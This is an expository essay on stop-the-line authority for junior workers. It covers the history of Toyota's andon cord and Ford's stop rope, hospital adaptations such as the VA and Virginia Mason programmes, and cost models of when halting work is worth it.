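# Stop-the-line authority for junior staff in hospitals and manufacturing

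## What stop-the-line authority is and where it began

Stop-the-line authority is a standing permission, and often a duty, for any worker to halt work without first asking a superior. The phrase comes from car assembly, where the line is the conveyor that carries vehicles past the workers. Most people who know the phrase associate it with Toyota. Hospitals adopted the phrase and the practice in the early 2000s.

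*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), written for BBC News, describes how Laura Wilshire stopped the assembly line at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Wilshire, who worked on the line, found something wrong with a seatbelt fitting on a Camry and pulled a cord to stop production. Five colleagues gathered, saw why the fitting had not screwed in properly, and fixed it. "I don't like to let something like that go," Wilshire said.

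A hospital case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. Jeremiah Otiso was a nurse working under a preceptor, an experienced colleague who supervises a newcomer. He believed that a patient's intravenous line was in upside down, which he thought could make the vein swell or even puncture an artery. He went to his preceptor, who wasn't sure, and neither was another colleague. They called in a third, who agreed with Otiso and commended him for not having pushed any fluid through the line.

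A plant manager or a chief surgeon has always been able to stop the work. Wilshire and Otiso had no such rank, but both held the work back before anyone senior had ruled on the problem. Otiso's case is harder because he still held the work back after his supervisor looked and could not confirm the fault.

People also stop work without any formal authority. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study from Romania, found that hospital staff relied on their own rules for when to stop. An intensive care nurse said that when a label didn't match the chart, or a wristband didn't match the patient, "I stop and ask for confirmation." These rules varied between departments, and the errors that staff prevented this way were never recorded in the incident system. A standing authority to stop work gives newcomers something firmer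 to rely on than one ward's habits, and it gives the organization a chance to learn about the stop.

### Signaling, pausing and halting

"Stopping the line" can mean raising a signal, pausing work until someone has looked at the problem, or halting it until the problem is solved. An organization can let everyone raise a signal but allow only supervisors to pause or halt work, and still say that its staff can stop the line.

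In a factory, an andon is a signal, given by cord, button or sensor, that shows where on a line there is a problem and calls someone to it. The Japanese word once meant a lamp of paper and bamboo, as Toyota UK explains. At Toyota's Burnaston plant in England, the cord runs the whole length of the line, and pulling it lights a board with the number of the workstation. The team leader, who has no fixed station and answers the signals of a small team, then comes to help. Each worker has a cycle time, which is the time to finish one job before the next vehicle arrives. If the problem goes away within that time, production carries on. Pulling the cord is a call for help, and most pulls do not stop the line.

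Toyota's own plants have described the andon system differently. A reader of Toyota UK Magazine's *Andon* pointed out that the Kentucky plant's website said the system "is not a line stop, it is more of an alert system", which did not seem to match the British guide. The reply was that both were essentially correct. The cord lets a worker signal for help at once and stop the line at the end of the current work cycle if nobody has cleared the problem by then. Toyota calls this arrangement the fixed-position stop.

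Otiso paused the work. During a pause, work waits until somebody competent has looked, and it resumes if that person finds nothing wrong. Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, publicly thanked Sara Means, a CT technician, for pausing in this way when two patient identifiers did not match.

A halt lasts longer because looking at the problem is not enough to end it. Toyota states the rule for its workers on its virtual plant tour: "Work won't resume until the problem is resolved." At Houston Methodist, Vallon Gray was packing a patient's blood to send for radioactive tagging when he saw that the name did not match the sticker. He and a colleague looked into it and, because the sample was not safe to use, decided to give it up and draw the blood again.

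In practice, a pause and a halt differ in who may restart the work, and on what grounds. Hospital software makes a related distinction between a soft stop, which is a warning the user can override, usually by acknowledging it, and a hard stop, which the user cannot pass alone. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a hard stop on an order that can proceed only after the user has consulted a pharmacist or a medical specialist. The same distinctions apply to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code. It can flag a doubt and carry on, wait for an answer, or decline to continue until something has changed.

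### What makes a stop honored

Written permission to stop work gives a junior worker very little idea of what will happen when she uses it. A stop is honored when the work halts, someone checks the concern, and nobody punishes the person who raised it. Otiso's case met all three conditions. His stop would still have been honored if the third colleague had found the intravenous line sound, as long as nobody punished Otiso for it.

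Each part can fail while the others hold. A colleague with more authority can carry on with the work, or the work can stop and nobody comes. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who built up Toyota's production system, seems to have had the second failure in mind when someone asked him how to define standard work for the people who support a line, since they cannot know in advance where the next problem will be. He answered, "Once the andon flashes, start moving; go fix the problem." Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* takes the quotation from a book by Takehiko Harada. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes the blog, says that many organizations install the signal and then keep their supervisors too busy to answer it, after which people stop using the cord. Graban offers no figures, but his explanation is plausible, because a worker who has pulled the cord twice and waited both times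 will probably expect to wait again.

Protection from punishment is the hardest part to verify. The VA launched its own program, the *Stop the Line for Patient Safety Initiative*, in 2013. It covered everyone from doctors and nurses to food service workers, and taught them a short script: say what you see, what worries you about it, and what you want to happen. The VA also promised to protect employees from retribution if they raised a concern. A policy can forbid dismissal or a bad review, but it is much less able to prevent a harsh remark in the corridor, which may be enough to keep a new nurse quiet the next time.

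### Looms, Ford and Toyota

In the earliest version of the idea, a machine rather than a worker stopped the work. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor who founded the Toyota Group, developed a power loom that stopped by itself when the weft broke. The weft is the thread that the shuttle carries across the cloth. If it broke on an ordinary power loom and nobody noticed, the machine went on feeding the lengthwise threads, the warp, into fabric with nothing running across it. Toyota's page about its production system gives the 1896 date, but a longer company history, *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, has the loom completed in 1897.

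Toyoda's later looms also stopped when a warp thread broke. On the Type G automatic loom of 1924, a small piece of sheet metal hung from each warp thread as a sensor, as AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)* describes. The thread's tension held the metal up. If the thread broke, the metal fell and the loom stopped.

Toyota traces its principle of jidoka to these machines. Jidoka, which the company loosely translates as "automation with a human touch", means that a machine or line stops when something abnormal happens instead of making more defects. From the beginning, stopping was meant to save labor as well as improve the cloth. The instruction manual for Toyoda's 1905 loom advertised that nobody had to watch the machine constantly, so one operator could run several at once. That saving helps to explain why a manufacturer would pay for a mechanism designed to interrupt production.

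The earliest well-documented stop cord for car workers was at Ford's River Rouge plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Edwin P. Norwood described it in his 1931 book *Ford: Men and Methods*, and *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford’s River Rouge Plant in 1931*, a 2013 post on Michel Baudin's blog, reprints the passages. A worker could halt the conveyor by throwing a switch or by reaching up to pull a cord like the one that signals a bus driver. Norwood wrote that any workman was at liberty to do this and added, "Indeed, he is expected to do so," so Ford's practice already included both the permission and the duty in the modern definition.

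When the conveyor stopped, a bell rang in a glass-walled control room on a balcony and a green light came on. Its position on the board showed the operator where the trouble was. If the workers there fixed the problem within two minutes, they sent an electrical "all's well", the light went out, and the operator sounded a warning siren before restarting the conveyor. If they took longer, a mechanic went to investigate. The operator recorded the place and length of every stoppage. In the incident Norwood watched, the light stayed on for about twenty seconds.

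Norwood's reasons for the cord differ from Toyota's. He says it protected Ford workers from accidents and from "becoming swamped by a too rapid flow of work", and that they could also pull it when the movement of materials became tangled. He does not give defective parts as a reason, whereas Toyoda's looms stopped to protect the product.

Toyota's own version grew out of its experience with looms. Ohno had worked at the Toyoda family's textile company, where he saw one person tend up to 20 automatic looms, and in 1949 he began looking for ways to let one machinist tend several machines. Toyota fitted its machine tools with micro-switches that shut them off automatically. Toyota's *Modernization of Facilities* acknowledges that this technology came from observations made in the United States.

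According to Harada, the first andon appeared on the engine machining line at what is now Toyota's Honsha plant. It was probably a button that workers pushed when they expected to run over the allotted time. This turned on a yellow light, and if the team had not caught up by a set point, the light turned red and the line stopped. Harada gives no year. A timeline that Lean Blog cites puts the first andon lights in 1957, Toyota UK dates the company's use of andon to 1950, and Toyota Europe credits the andon principle to Sakichi Toyoda and the 1924 loom. Toyota Europe seems to confuse andon with jidoka, since the loom was designed to stop without anyone signaling. The safest reading is that the first andon dates from sometime in the 1950s.

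It is plausible but unproven that Toyota got the idea from Ford. Eiji Toyoda, a member of the founding family and an executive of the car company, visited Ford's River Rouge plant in 1950. Another executive, Shoichi Saito, trained there later that year and brought back Ford's employee suggestion scheme. John Shook, who later wrote about Toyota, reportedly saw a copy of Norwood's book in a Toyota library. But Graban, who assembled these details, found no evidence of when the book arrived, who read it, or whether Ford still used the cord when the Toyota executives visited. Toyota could also have reached the same arrangement from its looms, because a machine that stops itself and a worker who may stop the line both follow from the rule of not passing on defects.

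According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker anywhere on the assembly line who notices an abnormality can stop production by pulling an overhead rope or pushing a button. In *The Birth of Lean*, Shimokawa and Fujimoto's (2009) collection of conversations with early Toyota figures, one speaker argues that even a worker exhausted by the job should stop the line, because that calls attention to a badly designed job. The same speaker concedes that some work, such as painting, does not allow stopping. Those jobs need another way to bring problems to light.

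### How the idea reached hospitals

Hospital executives brought the idea to medicine after seeing it used in Japan. In June 2002, a group of 30 from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was preparing to spend two weeks there studying Toyota's methods, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *How Virginia Mason became one of the first hospital systems*. On the trip, Cathie Furman, a nurse and senior vice president, saw a worker stop the line and people hurry over. Transforming Health Care's *Safety Crusade*, a book chapter, records her surprise that they had come to help, since she thought that in a hospital they would have come to shout. It also records her colleagues' worry that mistakes were so common in medicine that a hospital stopping for each one might never restart. They still went ahead and created the Patient Safety Alert, a system for any employee to report a danger to a patient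 and halt the activity.

In the same period, hospitals adopted the time-out, a required pause before the first incision in which the surgical team confirms the patient, the procedure and the site. *No signs of check-list fatigue*, a study of surgical teams at three hospitals, treats it as a safety checklist. Unlike a pull on Toyota's cord, the time-out is scheduled and happens whether or not anyone is worried. One advantage over the cord is that a junior nurse with a doubt only has to speak, because the work has already stopped.

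## From the pull to the restart on a Toyota assembly line

When a worker on a Toyota assembly line notices a problem and pulls the cord, the car in front of her keeps moving. The problem is usually ordinary. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Team Leaders*, Jamie Bonini, who heads the Toyota center that teaches the company's methods to other organizations, gives examples such as a part that won't fit, a scratch on the vehicle, or something that doesn't sound right.

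Suppose a worker has 60 seconds to do her job on each car, and 35 seconds in, she pulls the cord because a part won't fit. A lamp with her station's number lights up on the signboard and a tune plays. The team leader should reach her within eight seconds, by the standard Bonini gives in Lean Blog's *The Most Misunderstood Role in the Toyota Production System* (2026). He arrives at second 43 and asks what is wrong, and they have 17 seconds left. If they get the part in, he pulls the cord again to clear the signal, and the line never stops. If they don't, the line carries the car to the end of her station and stops there at second 60.

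Toyota's 1992 booklet outlines this sequence. The company's International Public Affairs Division wrote the booklet for outside readers, as Lean Blog's *What Toyota Said About Their Own Production System in 1992* (2026) points out, so it is evidence of how Toyota wanted the line to work. It doesn't cover how a supervisor should treat the person who pulled the rope. Mark Graban's account of a 2012 plant visit, in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?*, gives the outline some support. From a mezzanine, he often saw the light come on, heard the music and saw a team leader arrive within seconds. He saw the line stop once.

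The time the leader has before the line stops depends on when the worker pulls the cord. In *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, Jeffrey Liker and David Meier put the gap between the pull and the stop at roughly 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*. The Systems Thinker (2010) puts it at about a minute. The two figures are compatible if workers usually notice a problem partway through the job, because the leader has only the rest of the cycle to respond. A leader who takes the full eight seconds to arrive will miss a five-second window, and the line will stop even though both people did what Toyota asks of them.

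Many pulls need only a few seconds of help. Ballé reports in *How and Where Should I Start Using Andons?* (2015) that most of the pulls he saw on Toyota lines came from workers who were running late. The team leader took over a small part of the job until the worker was back on pace. Ballé saw only one case of real doubt about the quality of a part. Quick help like this probably explains much of the gap between the number of pulls and the number of stops.

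Bonini says the leader may temporarily contain the problem within the cycle and then start looking for the cause, so a cleared signal doesn't always mean the problem is gone. Toyota's rule that work won't resume until someone resolves the problem is therefore stricter than the practice in the seconds before a stop, when a temporary fix can be enough to keep the line moving.

### Why the line waits for a fixed position

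Lean Blog reports that Toyota's booklet gives two reasons for the delay. The delay gives the supervisor time to deal with the problem, and it keeps the stations in step if the line stops.

The second reason is that stopping the line the moment someone pulled the cord would catch the other workers in the middle of their tasks. Martin, a retired professor who wrote a study guide to a later edition of the booklet, explains that the fixed position is the point where every process on the line has completed one work cycle. Everyone has finished one car and not yet started the next. In *Fixed Position Stop System*, Miller gives the example of a worker who has tightened half the bolts when the work breaks off and may come back and forget the rest. An immediate halt for one badly fitting part could therefore cause new defects at stations where nothing had been wrong.

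Lean Enterprise Institute's *Fixed-Position Stop System* also attributes the delay to workers' reluctance to pull the cord if doing so would stop the entire line at once. With the delay, a worker who is unsure about a part can ask for help without interrupting everyone else, and the line loses nothing if she is wrong. Although the delay keeps a pull from stopping the line immediately, it probably leads workers to pull the cord earlier and more often.

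Miller says that a safety problem should stop the line immediately, wherever the car is. According to a reader's comment under Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons*, Toyota has three types of pull box. One triggers the fixed-position stop. Another triggers a "temporary" stop, which shuts the line down at once, for instance where equipment can't travel as far as the fixed position. The third is for a "planned" stop, which shows that the line is down for reasons outside its control. The commenter gives no credentials, so the details are uncertain, but the general point is sound. Although the end of the cycle is a safe place to stop a car, waiting for it may be dangerous if someone's hand is caught.

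### If nobody comes

If the team leader is busy at another station and nobody answers the lamp, the line still stops under the rule in Toyota's booklet. The pull has already scheduled a stop for the end of the cycle, which will happen unless someone cancels it. The booklet's description doesn't cover unanswered calls separately, but Miller confirms that the line stops if the leader hasn't come by the time the car reaches the fixed position.

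*Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology teaching note that Flinchbaugh drew from his 1998 thesis, describes a different rule. Each worker in the factory can signal for help if there is a quality problem, and then "the team leader makes a decision on whether or not to stop the line." Under this rule, if nobody answers the call, the car moves on to the next station with the part still loose.

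When the leader arrives in time, the two rules can look identical, because under both the leader examines the part and the line either stops or keeps going. Toyota's leader can cancel a stop without the worker's agreement, so the worker doesn't have the final say under either rule. Toyota does give her control of the default, which matters most when the leader is absent, slow or undecided. Toyota's line then stops, while the line in Flinchbaugh's note keeps running.

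The rules also differ in what happens if the leader does nothing. At Toyota the line stops, so a leader who wants to keep it moving has to clear the signal, usually while standing next to the worker who raised it. In Flinchbaugh's version the line keeps moving unless the leader decides to stop it. This gives managers different incentives. If a Toyota plant has too few team leaders, unanswered calls stop the line on the same shift, and everyone can see it. When a stop needs the leader's decision, unanswered calls lead to defects that somebody else may find much later or not at all.

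The teaching note shouldn't be given too much weight, because its rule appears in a short footnote for students and Flinchbaugh may have been compressing a description of Toyota's system. The same footnote says that the leader will, if at all possible, make sure the problem is fixed before leaving the workstation. Still, some factories do seem to have separated calling for help from stopping the line. A former Ford employee, commenting on Lean Blog's post about cords and buttons, wrote that Ford had used two buttons since 2009. A white one called the team leader, and a red one stopped the line if the leader couldn't solve the problem. Graban replied that needing a second button would seem to discourage stops. He is probably right, because someone has to make a separate decision to stop the line while the car is already moving away, but the exchange includes no figures on how often Ford's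 line stopped.

Hospitals can have the same weakness even without buttons. Graban has seen a hospital route calls from its patient-safety stop-the-line system to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. A nurse who reaches voicemail has raised a signal, but the signal alone doesn't stop the work, so she has to decide on her own whether to keep it waiting.

### Restarting, and how far a stop spreads

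Once the line has stopped, the problem starts to move up the hierarchy. Ballé describes the team leader's task as helping the supervisor restart the line as quickly as possible. The Systems Thinker describes an escalation that could eventually bring in the plant manager. People several ranks above a junior worker may therefore work to end a stop that she can trigger without asking anyone.

At the Burnaston plant, somebody pulls the cord a second time to restart the line once the problem is solved, according to Toyota UK Magazine. A second pull also cancels a stop if the line hasn't yet reached the fixed position. Liker and Meier add that Toyota sounds an alarm to signal the restart. They say workers then need a little time to get back in step, like cars that don't all move off together when a traffic light turns green. The leader can avoid this delay by clearing the signal within the cycle.

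In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, an assembly line is a series of straight segments joined by U-shaped turns, with a small store of cars, called a buffer, at each turn. When one segment stops, the next keeps working through the cars in the buffer. This differs from a popular description, common in infographics on LinkedIn, that any one worker can stop the whole factory. Toyota's own publications have encouraged that description. Toyota UK Magazine writes that "the entire line will pause" if nobody can resolve the problem in time.

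Flinchbaugh estimates that a segment has roughly 20 to 40 workstations, all of which halt when a worker's pull becomes a stop. A long stop can spread because the buffers hold only a few minutes' work, and the next segment will eventually run out of cars. An ordinary stop ends well before the whole plant is idle.

The buffers look odd in a Toyota factory, since the company normally treats inventory as waste. Flinchbaugh says they separate the segments enough for each team to make its own decisions about stopping. In a traditional plant with no buffers, hundreds of stations would be on the same line, and one worker's doubt about a seatbelt could hold up all of them, which would probably worry managers. Toyota can give junior workers this authority partly because the building's layout limits how much any one of them can interrupt.

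### The team leader's job

None of this works well unless somebody is free to come. Toyota's booklet calls this person the supervisor, but on the floor it is normally the team leader, who ranks below the first level of management. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Team Leader* describes an hourly worker who knows every job on the team and takes no disciplinary action. The group leader, who typically oversees four or five team leaders, handles performance reviews and discipline. So when a worker pulls the cord, the first person to arrive is someone who used to do her job and can't formally punish her, which should make it easier for her to admit that she has fallen behind.

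The teams are small, though accounts of their size differ. Taninecz (2026), in *The Role of Lean Team Leader*, gives four to six people per leader, while the institute's definition gives five to eight. Graban counted about eight on his visit, and Flinchbaugh's note gives six to ten. The differences may reflect different plants and years. Bonini thinks a leader with more than six people will struggle to do the whole job. The leader might still be able to answer the calls, but would have too little time to stop the problems from coming back.

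A team leader can follow Ohno's instruction to start moving when the light flashes only if he can drop whatever he is doing. Harada, whose book preserves the remark, warned managers against giving routine production work to a team leader who may look idle when no lamp is flashing, Lean Blog reports. The next worker who pulls the cord then has to wait for the leader to finish that work, and falls further behind. Toyota does occasionally have a team leader fill in for an absent worker, Bonini says, and another leader then covers both teams. That leader has to answer calls from eight workers, so a call is more likely to go past the end of the cycle.

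Between calls, the team leader looks for the causes of the most recent ones. Michelle Thomas, who started on the line at Georgetown, Kentucky, in 1987 and later became a team leader, told a conference in 2026 about a defect that came back three times with the same team member. The third time, she realized that she had been applying temporary fixes without finding the root cause. Her story shows a weakness in letting leaders clear a signal with a temporary fix. Everyone can respond properly and keep the line moving while the cause remains, so the same worker has to pull the cord again later. Liker says that Toyota expects team leaders to solve a problem within five days or pass it to the group leader, which at least limits how long a temporary fix can last.

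The leader also writes the standard instructions for each job, checks that people follow them and trains newcomers. At the same conference, Bonini concluded from this division of labor that "this is not an empowerment system." The worker's main duty is to do the job to the standard, and to pull the cord when she can't. Improving the work is mostly the team leader's responsibility, though workers can join in. This role may sound less inspiring than the one in the usual account of the cord, but it is also much less demanding for a junior person. She only has to notice that something is off and say so. Someone else has to find out why, and she doesn't need to propose a remedy or win an argument.

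For the same reason, Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce a stop-the-line system until they have a fairly stable process and leaders who can respond to calls. If a company installs cords on an unstable line, workers will call for help faster than anyone can respond. Toyota's rule is to stop the line when nobody comes, so the line would be stopped for much of the day. Managers might then be tempted to change the rule instead of hiring the leaders.

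### From cords to buttons

In 2014 *Automotive News* reported that Toyota was cutting its "fabled" andon cord and replacing it with buttons. Some readers wrongly took the headline to mean that the company was giving up on the idea behind the cord. The Lean Thinker's *Oh No! Toyota is "Cutting the andon cord!"* (2014) quotes the details. The call buttons were yellow and sat at waist height along the line. A Toyota subsidiary first used them at a plant in Miyagi, and Toyota then installed them at its Tsutsumi plant in Toyota City during a 2013 renovation.

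Toyota had used buttons before, probably on its first andon. Wireless buttons appealed to the company in 2014 mostly for practical reasons. They reduced the clutter above the line and were easier to reposition, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory "Andon Cord" for Wireless Buttons*.

A button is harder to reach than a cord, because it is in one place while a worker can pull the cord from anywhere along her station. *Toyota Cutting the Fabled Andon Cord, Symbol of Toyota Way* (2014), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, makes this point and adds that a button gives a more precise location for the problem. Cords could also stay where they were when engineers rearranged the line, whereas moving a button meant rewiring it until wireless buttons became available. Even with wireless buttons, some workers have to walk further to call for help, which matters when the window may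 be only five seconds long. The commenter who described the three types of pull box thought that getting rid of cords altogether would be "a dumb idea" because of this extra distance.

One solution is to move the button along with the work. When Graban visited a Toyota plant in Japan in November 2014, he found yellow buttons on the rolling tool carts that workers used in some assembly zones, while final assembly still had cords. Both set off the lights and chimes and brought a team leader almost immediately. Toyota hadn't said in 2014 how long it would take to convert all its plants to buttons. Its current material still describes both devices, with a worker pressing a call button in the virtual tour and an operator pulling a stop cord on the page about the production system.

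## What a stop costs and when it is worth it

A halt has a downside whether or not the worker who called it was right. While an assembly line stands still, the plant pays people to wait and builds no cars. A paused operation keeps a room and a surgical team occupied and a patient under anesthesia. The harm a halt might prevent is often much greater, but nobody can be sure beforehand that any harm would occur.

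### The break-even probability

The basic rule is to stop when the chance that something is wrong, multiplied by the harm avoided by acting now, exceeds the cost of the halt. Call the chance of a fault p, the harm avoided L and the cost of the halt C. If the work goes on, the expected loss is p × L. If it stops, the loss is C. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = C / L

A stop is worth its cost whenever p is higher than that.

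L covers only the harm that stopping now would avoid, which may be much less than the total harm the fault could cause. If an inspector at the end of the line would find a loose seatbelt anyway, L is the extra cost of fixing it there instead of at the station. If nobody would find it until the car crashed, L is far larger because it includes any injury or death that results from the loose belt.

Suppose, for illustration, that halting a car assembly line costs $60 in idle wages, and that a badly fitted part costs $600 more to repair once other parts cover it. The break-even probability is 60/600, or 10 percent, so the worker should stop the line if she thinks the chance that the part is wrong is higher than that.

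Suppose a nurse thinks the team may be about to operate on the wrong side and wants one minute to check a scan. If, again only for illustration, the minute costs $50 and the mistake would cost the patient and the hospital $100,000, the break-even probability is 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. At that probability, 1,999 out of 2,000 pauses would turn up nothing, and the $100,000 saved by the other one would cover the cost of all 2,000.

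The nurse's calculation leaves out any harm from the pause itself. If the surgeon is controlling a bleed, a minute's delay might carry a 1 percent chance of an equally costly injury. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost of the pause and raises the break-even probability to just over one in 100. The nurse may therefore need a stronger doubt to justify a pause mid-operation than before the incision.

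Workers often have more than one doubt at a time. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) deals with a process that can go wrong in several ways. It proves that the best policy has a stopping threshold for each possible fault, and that each threshold depends on how likely the other faults are. In the car example, a 6 percent chance of a $600 fault doesn't justify a $60 halt, but two separate faults at 6 percent each do, because their combined expected loss is $72. The paper also finds that if inspections are far enough apart, it is best to stop at the outset rather than run on and risk the cost of an undetected fault.

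Nobody will do these sums with 25 seconds left in the work cycle, but the people who write the policy can use them to work out roughly how sure a worker needs to be before stopping the work, and then tell her.

### How far one worker's stop reaches

The cost of a halt depends heavily on how many other people have to stop too. We can quantify this for the plant in Flinchbaugh's teaching case, which has six line segments of 33 workstations each, 198 in all. A car spends 103 seconds at each station, and the buffer between one segment and the next can hold 15 cars. Based on Toyota data, Flinchbaugh assumes one line stop for every 550 jobs.

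The teaching note doesn't make clear whether those 550 jobs are at one station or on the whole line. The calculation below assumes one station, as does the model in Flinchbaugh's thesis, *Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design* (1998). On that assumption, a problem at any one worker's station stops the line about once every 16 hours of production.

The chance that a station gets through a cycle without a stop is 1 − 1/550. For a line of n stations to keep moving, all of them have to get through, so the chance that the line stops in a given cycle is:

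1 − (1 − 1/550)^n

| Stations that stop together | Chance of a stop in each cycle | Running time between stops | Working time lost if the stop lasts one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 550 cycles (16 hours) | 2 minutes |
| 33 (one segment) | 5.8% | 17 cycles (30 minutes) | 57 minutes |
| 198 (whole plant, no buffers) | 30% | 3.3 cycles (6 minutes) | 5.7 hours |
| 500 (a very large plant, no buffers) | 60% | 1.7 cycles (3 minutes) | 14 hours |

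The last column assumes one worker per station. The buffers don't reduce the number of stops. With six segments, a stop still happens about every five minutes, but only 33 people wait each time.

At an illustrative dollar a minute, the 57 minutes lost in one segment cost about $57, close to the $60 in the car example. Without buffers, the same stop costs about $340, and the break-even probability for the $600 defect rises from about 10 percent to 57 percent. A worker who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a part is loose should therefore stop the line in the plant with buffers but let it run in the plant without them. A manager in the plant without buffers who tells junior staff to stop only when they are fairly sure may be responding sensibly to the plant's bad design.

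The design also affects how many cars the plant can build. If an ordinary stop lasts one cycle, as Flinchbaugh assumes, a line of 198 stations without buffers would run 77 percent of the time and build about 215 cars in an eight-hour shift. In Flinchbaugh's model, the plant with buffers builds about 242. Demand in the case is 480 cars a day over two shifts, so the plant with buffers just meets it, and the plant without them falls about 50 cars a day short.

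The thesis also contains a much larger estimate, that a factory with no buffers produces 60 percent less than one with a buffer for every process. This looks too high, because the efficiency formula in Flinchbaugh's spreadsheet gives a loss of about 37 percent even for 500 stations.

In Flinchbaugh's model, the average buffer holds about six cars, enough to supply the next segment for ten minutes, but that segment still has no car to work on about 8 percent of the time. Making the buffer bigger helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, while every extra space takes up floor and conveyor. The model leaves out major breakdowns and treats each shortage of cars as an independent event. Flinchbaugh acknowledges that breakdowns in real plants cause failures in bunches, which can empty a buffer that would easily cover the same number of failures spread over a day.

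The figure of 550 jobs per stop also comes from Toyota, which had spent decades solving problems. Flinchbaugh was designing a factory for Chrysler, which had no figure of its own because it had never used an andon system. With 300 jobs per stop, which Flinchbaugh offers only as an example, output falls by 4.5 percent. Each segment would stop about every 16 minutes instead of every 30, according to the formula.

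The cost of a stop also depends on the work schedule. According to Flinchbaugh, Toyota's assembly plants run two eight-hour shifts with time left after each, so they can build the missing cars in overtime and refill the buffers. A plant that runs three shifts back to back has no spare time. If it can sell every car it makes, a stop costs it the profit on the cars it didn't build, which is probably a good deal more than the idle wages.

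### Stopping or repairing later

Car factories can usually tag a faulty car and repair it after it leaves the line instead of stopping the line. Engineers have built several models to compare the two options, and the results differ partly because the models measure different things.

In *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005), Li and Blumenfeld, working at General Motors, derived formulas for the rate at which a line with andon produces defect-free jobs. They found that stopping to solve problems produces more defect-free jobs when repair time is short. They published further work on the subject in *Quantitative analysis of a transfer production line with Andon* (2006).

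Repair time matters a great deal, as a simplified count of cars shows. If nobody repairs a defective car later, letting it go loses the plant one good car. Stopping the line loses roughly one car for each cycle it stands still. A half-cycle stop therefore gains half a car on balance, while a three-cycle stop loses two, unless the same fault would have spoiled the following cars as well. The fixed-position stop helps because the team leader can do much of the repair while the line is still moving.

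The case for stopping the line is weaker when a factory has a good repair shop. *The good, the bad and the ugly* (1990) compared repair on the line with repair at a separate station, using rates of defects and inspection errors consistent with a real factory. The model assumed that stopping speeds up repairs and lowers the defect rate by making workers more aware of defects. Even so, in many instances the line that stopped had lower output than the line that sent its defects to the repair shop. The best arrangement divided the line into segments with buffers between them, and even small buffers raised output substantially. This result supports Toyota's layout.

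Shin and Min (1995), in *An analysis of line‐stop strategy in just‐in‐time manufacturing*, reached a conclusion more favorable to stopping. They compared expected total cost instead of output and found that stopping the line saved more than scrapping defects or repairing them off the line. Their model covers just-in-time plants, which keep very little stock, and has workers repair each defect as soon as it occurs. The savings were calculated in computational experiments, not measured in factories, so they show only that stopping can be cheaper under the model's conditions.

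The 1990 and 1995 results can both be right. A line that stops may build fewer cars but cost less overall if those cars need less repair and cause fewer problems later. The 1990 result is more relevant to a plant with more orders than it can fill, while cost is the better guide for one with spare capacity.

Repairing later also works only while the repair shop can keep up. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of Stellantis, which now owns Chrysler, told analysts that too many of its US-built vehicles needed rework, and he named the Sterling Heights plant, which builds the Ram 1500 truck. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes him as saying that when the backlog gets bad enough, you have to "stop the main plant to do the job ..." A comparison that assumes unlimited repair capacity leaves out the risk that repairs put off to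 keep the line moving can stop it anyway.

Whether a stop prevents further defects depends on what caused the current one. *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line* (Kim, 2005) uses a broken thread on a loom as an example of a persistent fault, because everything the loom makes afterward is bad until someone mends the thread. Stopping at once is clearly right in that case. Other defects are random, and one bad part doesn't make the next one more likely to be bad. Stopping the machine after a random defect loses working time without improving any later part.

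Real machines have both kinds of fault, and the operator usually can't tell which kind it is from a single bad part. Kim modeled a line of two machines and a buffer to compare stopping at the first bad part with waiting for two in a row. Stopping at the first did better when repairs were quick and a machine in good order rarely made a bad part. In the main example, where repairs took five to eight cycles on average, this meant no more than about three bad parts in a thousand. Toyota's usual standard of more than 99.99 percent good parts is well within that limit.

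Kim assumes perfectly reliable inspection, and notes that false alarms would make stopping at the first defect less attractive. A factory that copies Toyota's rule while its machines still produce many random defects may lose more good parts than it saves. This risk supports Liker and Meier's advice to make the process fairly stable before introducing stops. Some companies choose a much looser rule. The Lean Enterprise Institute describes an electronics company that set each machine to stop only after about ten faulty components in a row, and to sort out the occasional bad one without stopping.

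### Learning and silence

All these comparisons treat the rate of defects as mostly fixed. *The good, the bad and the ugly* allows for some improvement from greater awareness, but the main argument for stopping is that each stop can permanently remove the cause of a defect. A stop that costs $60 and saves only $40 on the car in front of the worker fails the break-even test. If it also leads the team to a worn tool that would have caused ten more such defects, it saves $440 in total.

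Flinchbaugh describes how downtime rises when a plant introduces andon, because the line now stops for problems that a repair shop used to handle. Managers come under pressure to keep the line running, and the quickest way to do that is to abandon the system. If they keep it, the team solves the problems that stop the line, and downtime settles below its original level. Flinchbaugh's account is a diagram of cause and effect without measurements from a plant, so a manager can't use it to predict how long downtime will stay high. It does explain why almost any stop-the-line system would look like a mistake in a trial of a few days.

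Kim accepts that the models leave out workers' motivation and learning, and suggests that stopping at the first defect might be best in the long run even in plants where the models predict otherwise. Buffers between segments reduce the production lost when a worker stops the line, but they can also make it harder to learn from the problem. The more cars that sit between two segments, the longer a defect can wait before the next team finds it, and the harder it is to trace the cause.

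A more serious gap in the models is the assumption that someone signals every problem that people or machines detect. In Flinchbaugh's model, fewer stops mean more cars, and more jobs between stops represent a factory that has become better at finding and correcting problems. But the number of jobs between stops would rise just as much if workers saw the same problems and did not pull the cord. If half of them did this, the number would go from 550 to 1,100 and the model would predict higher output, even though the defects continued down the line.

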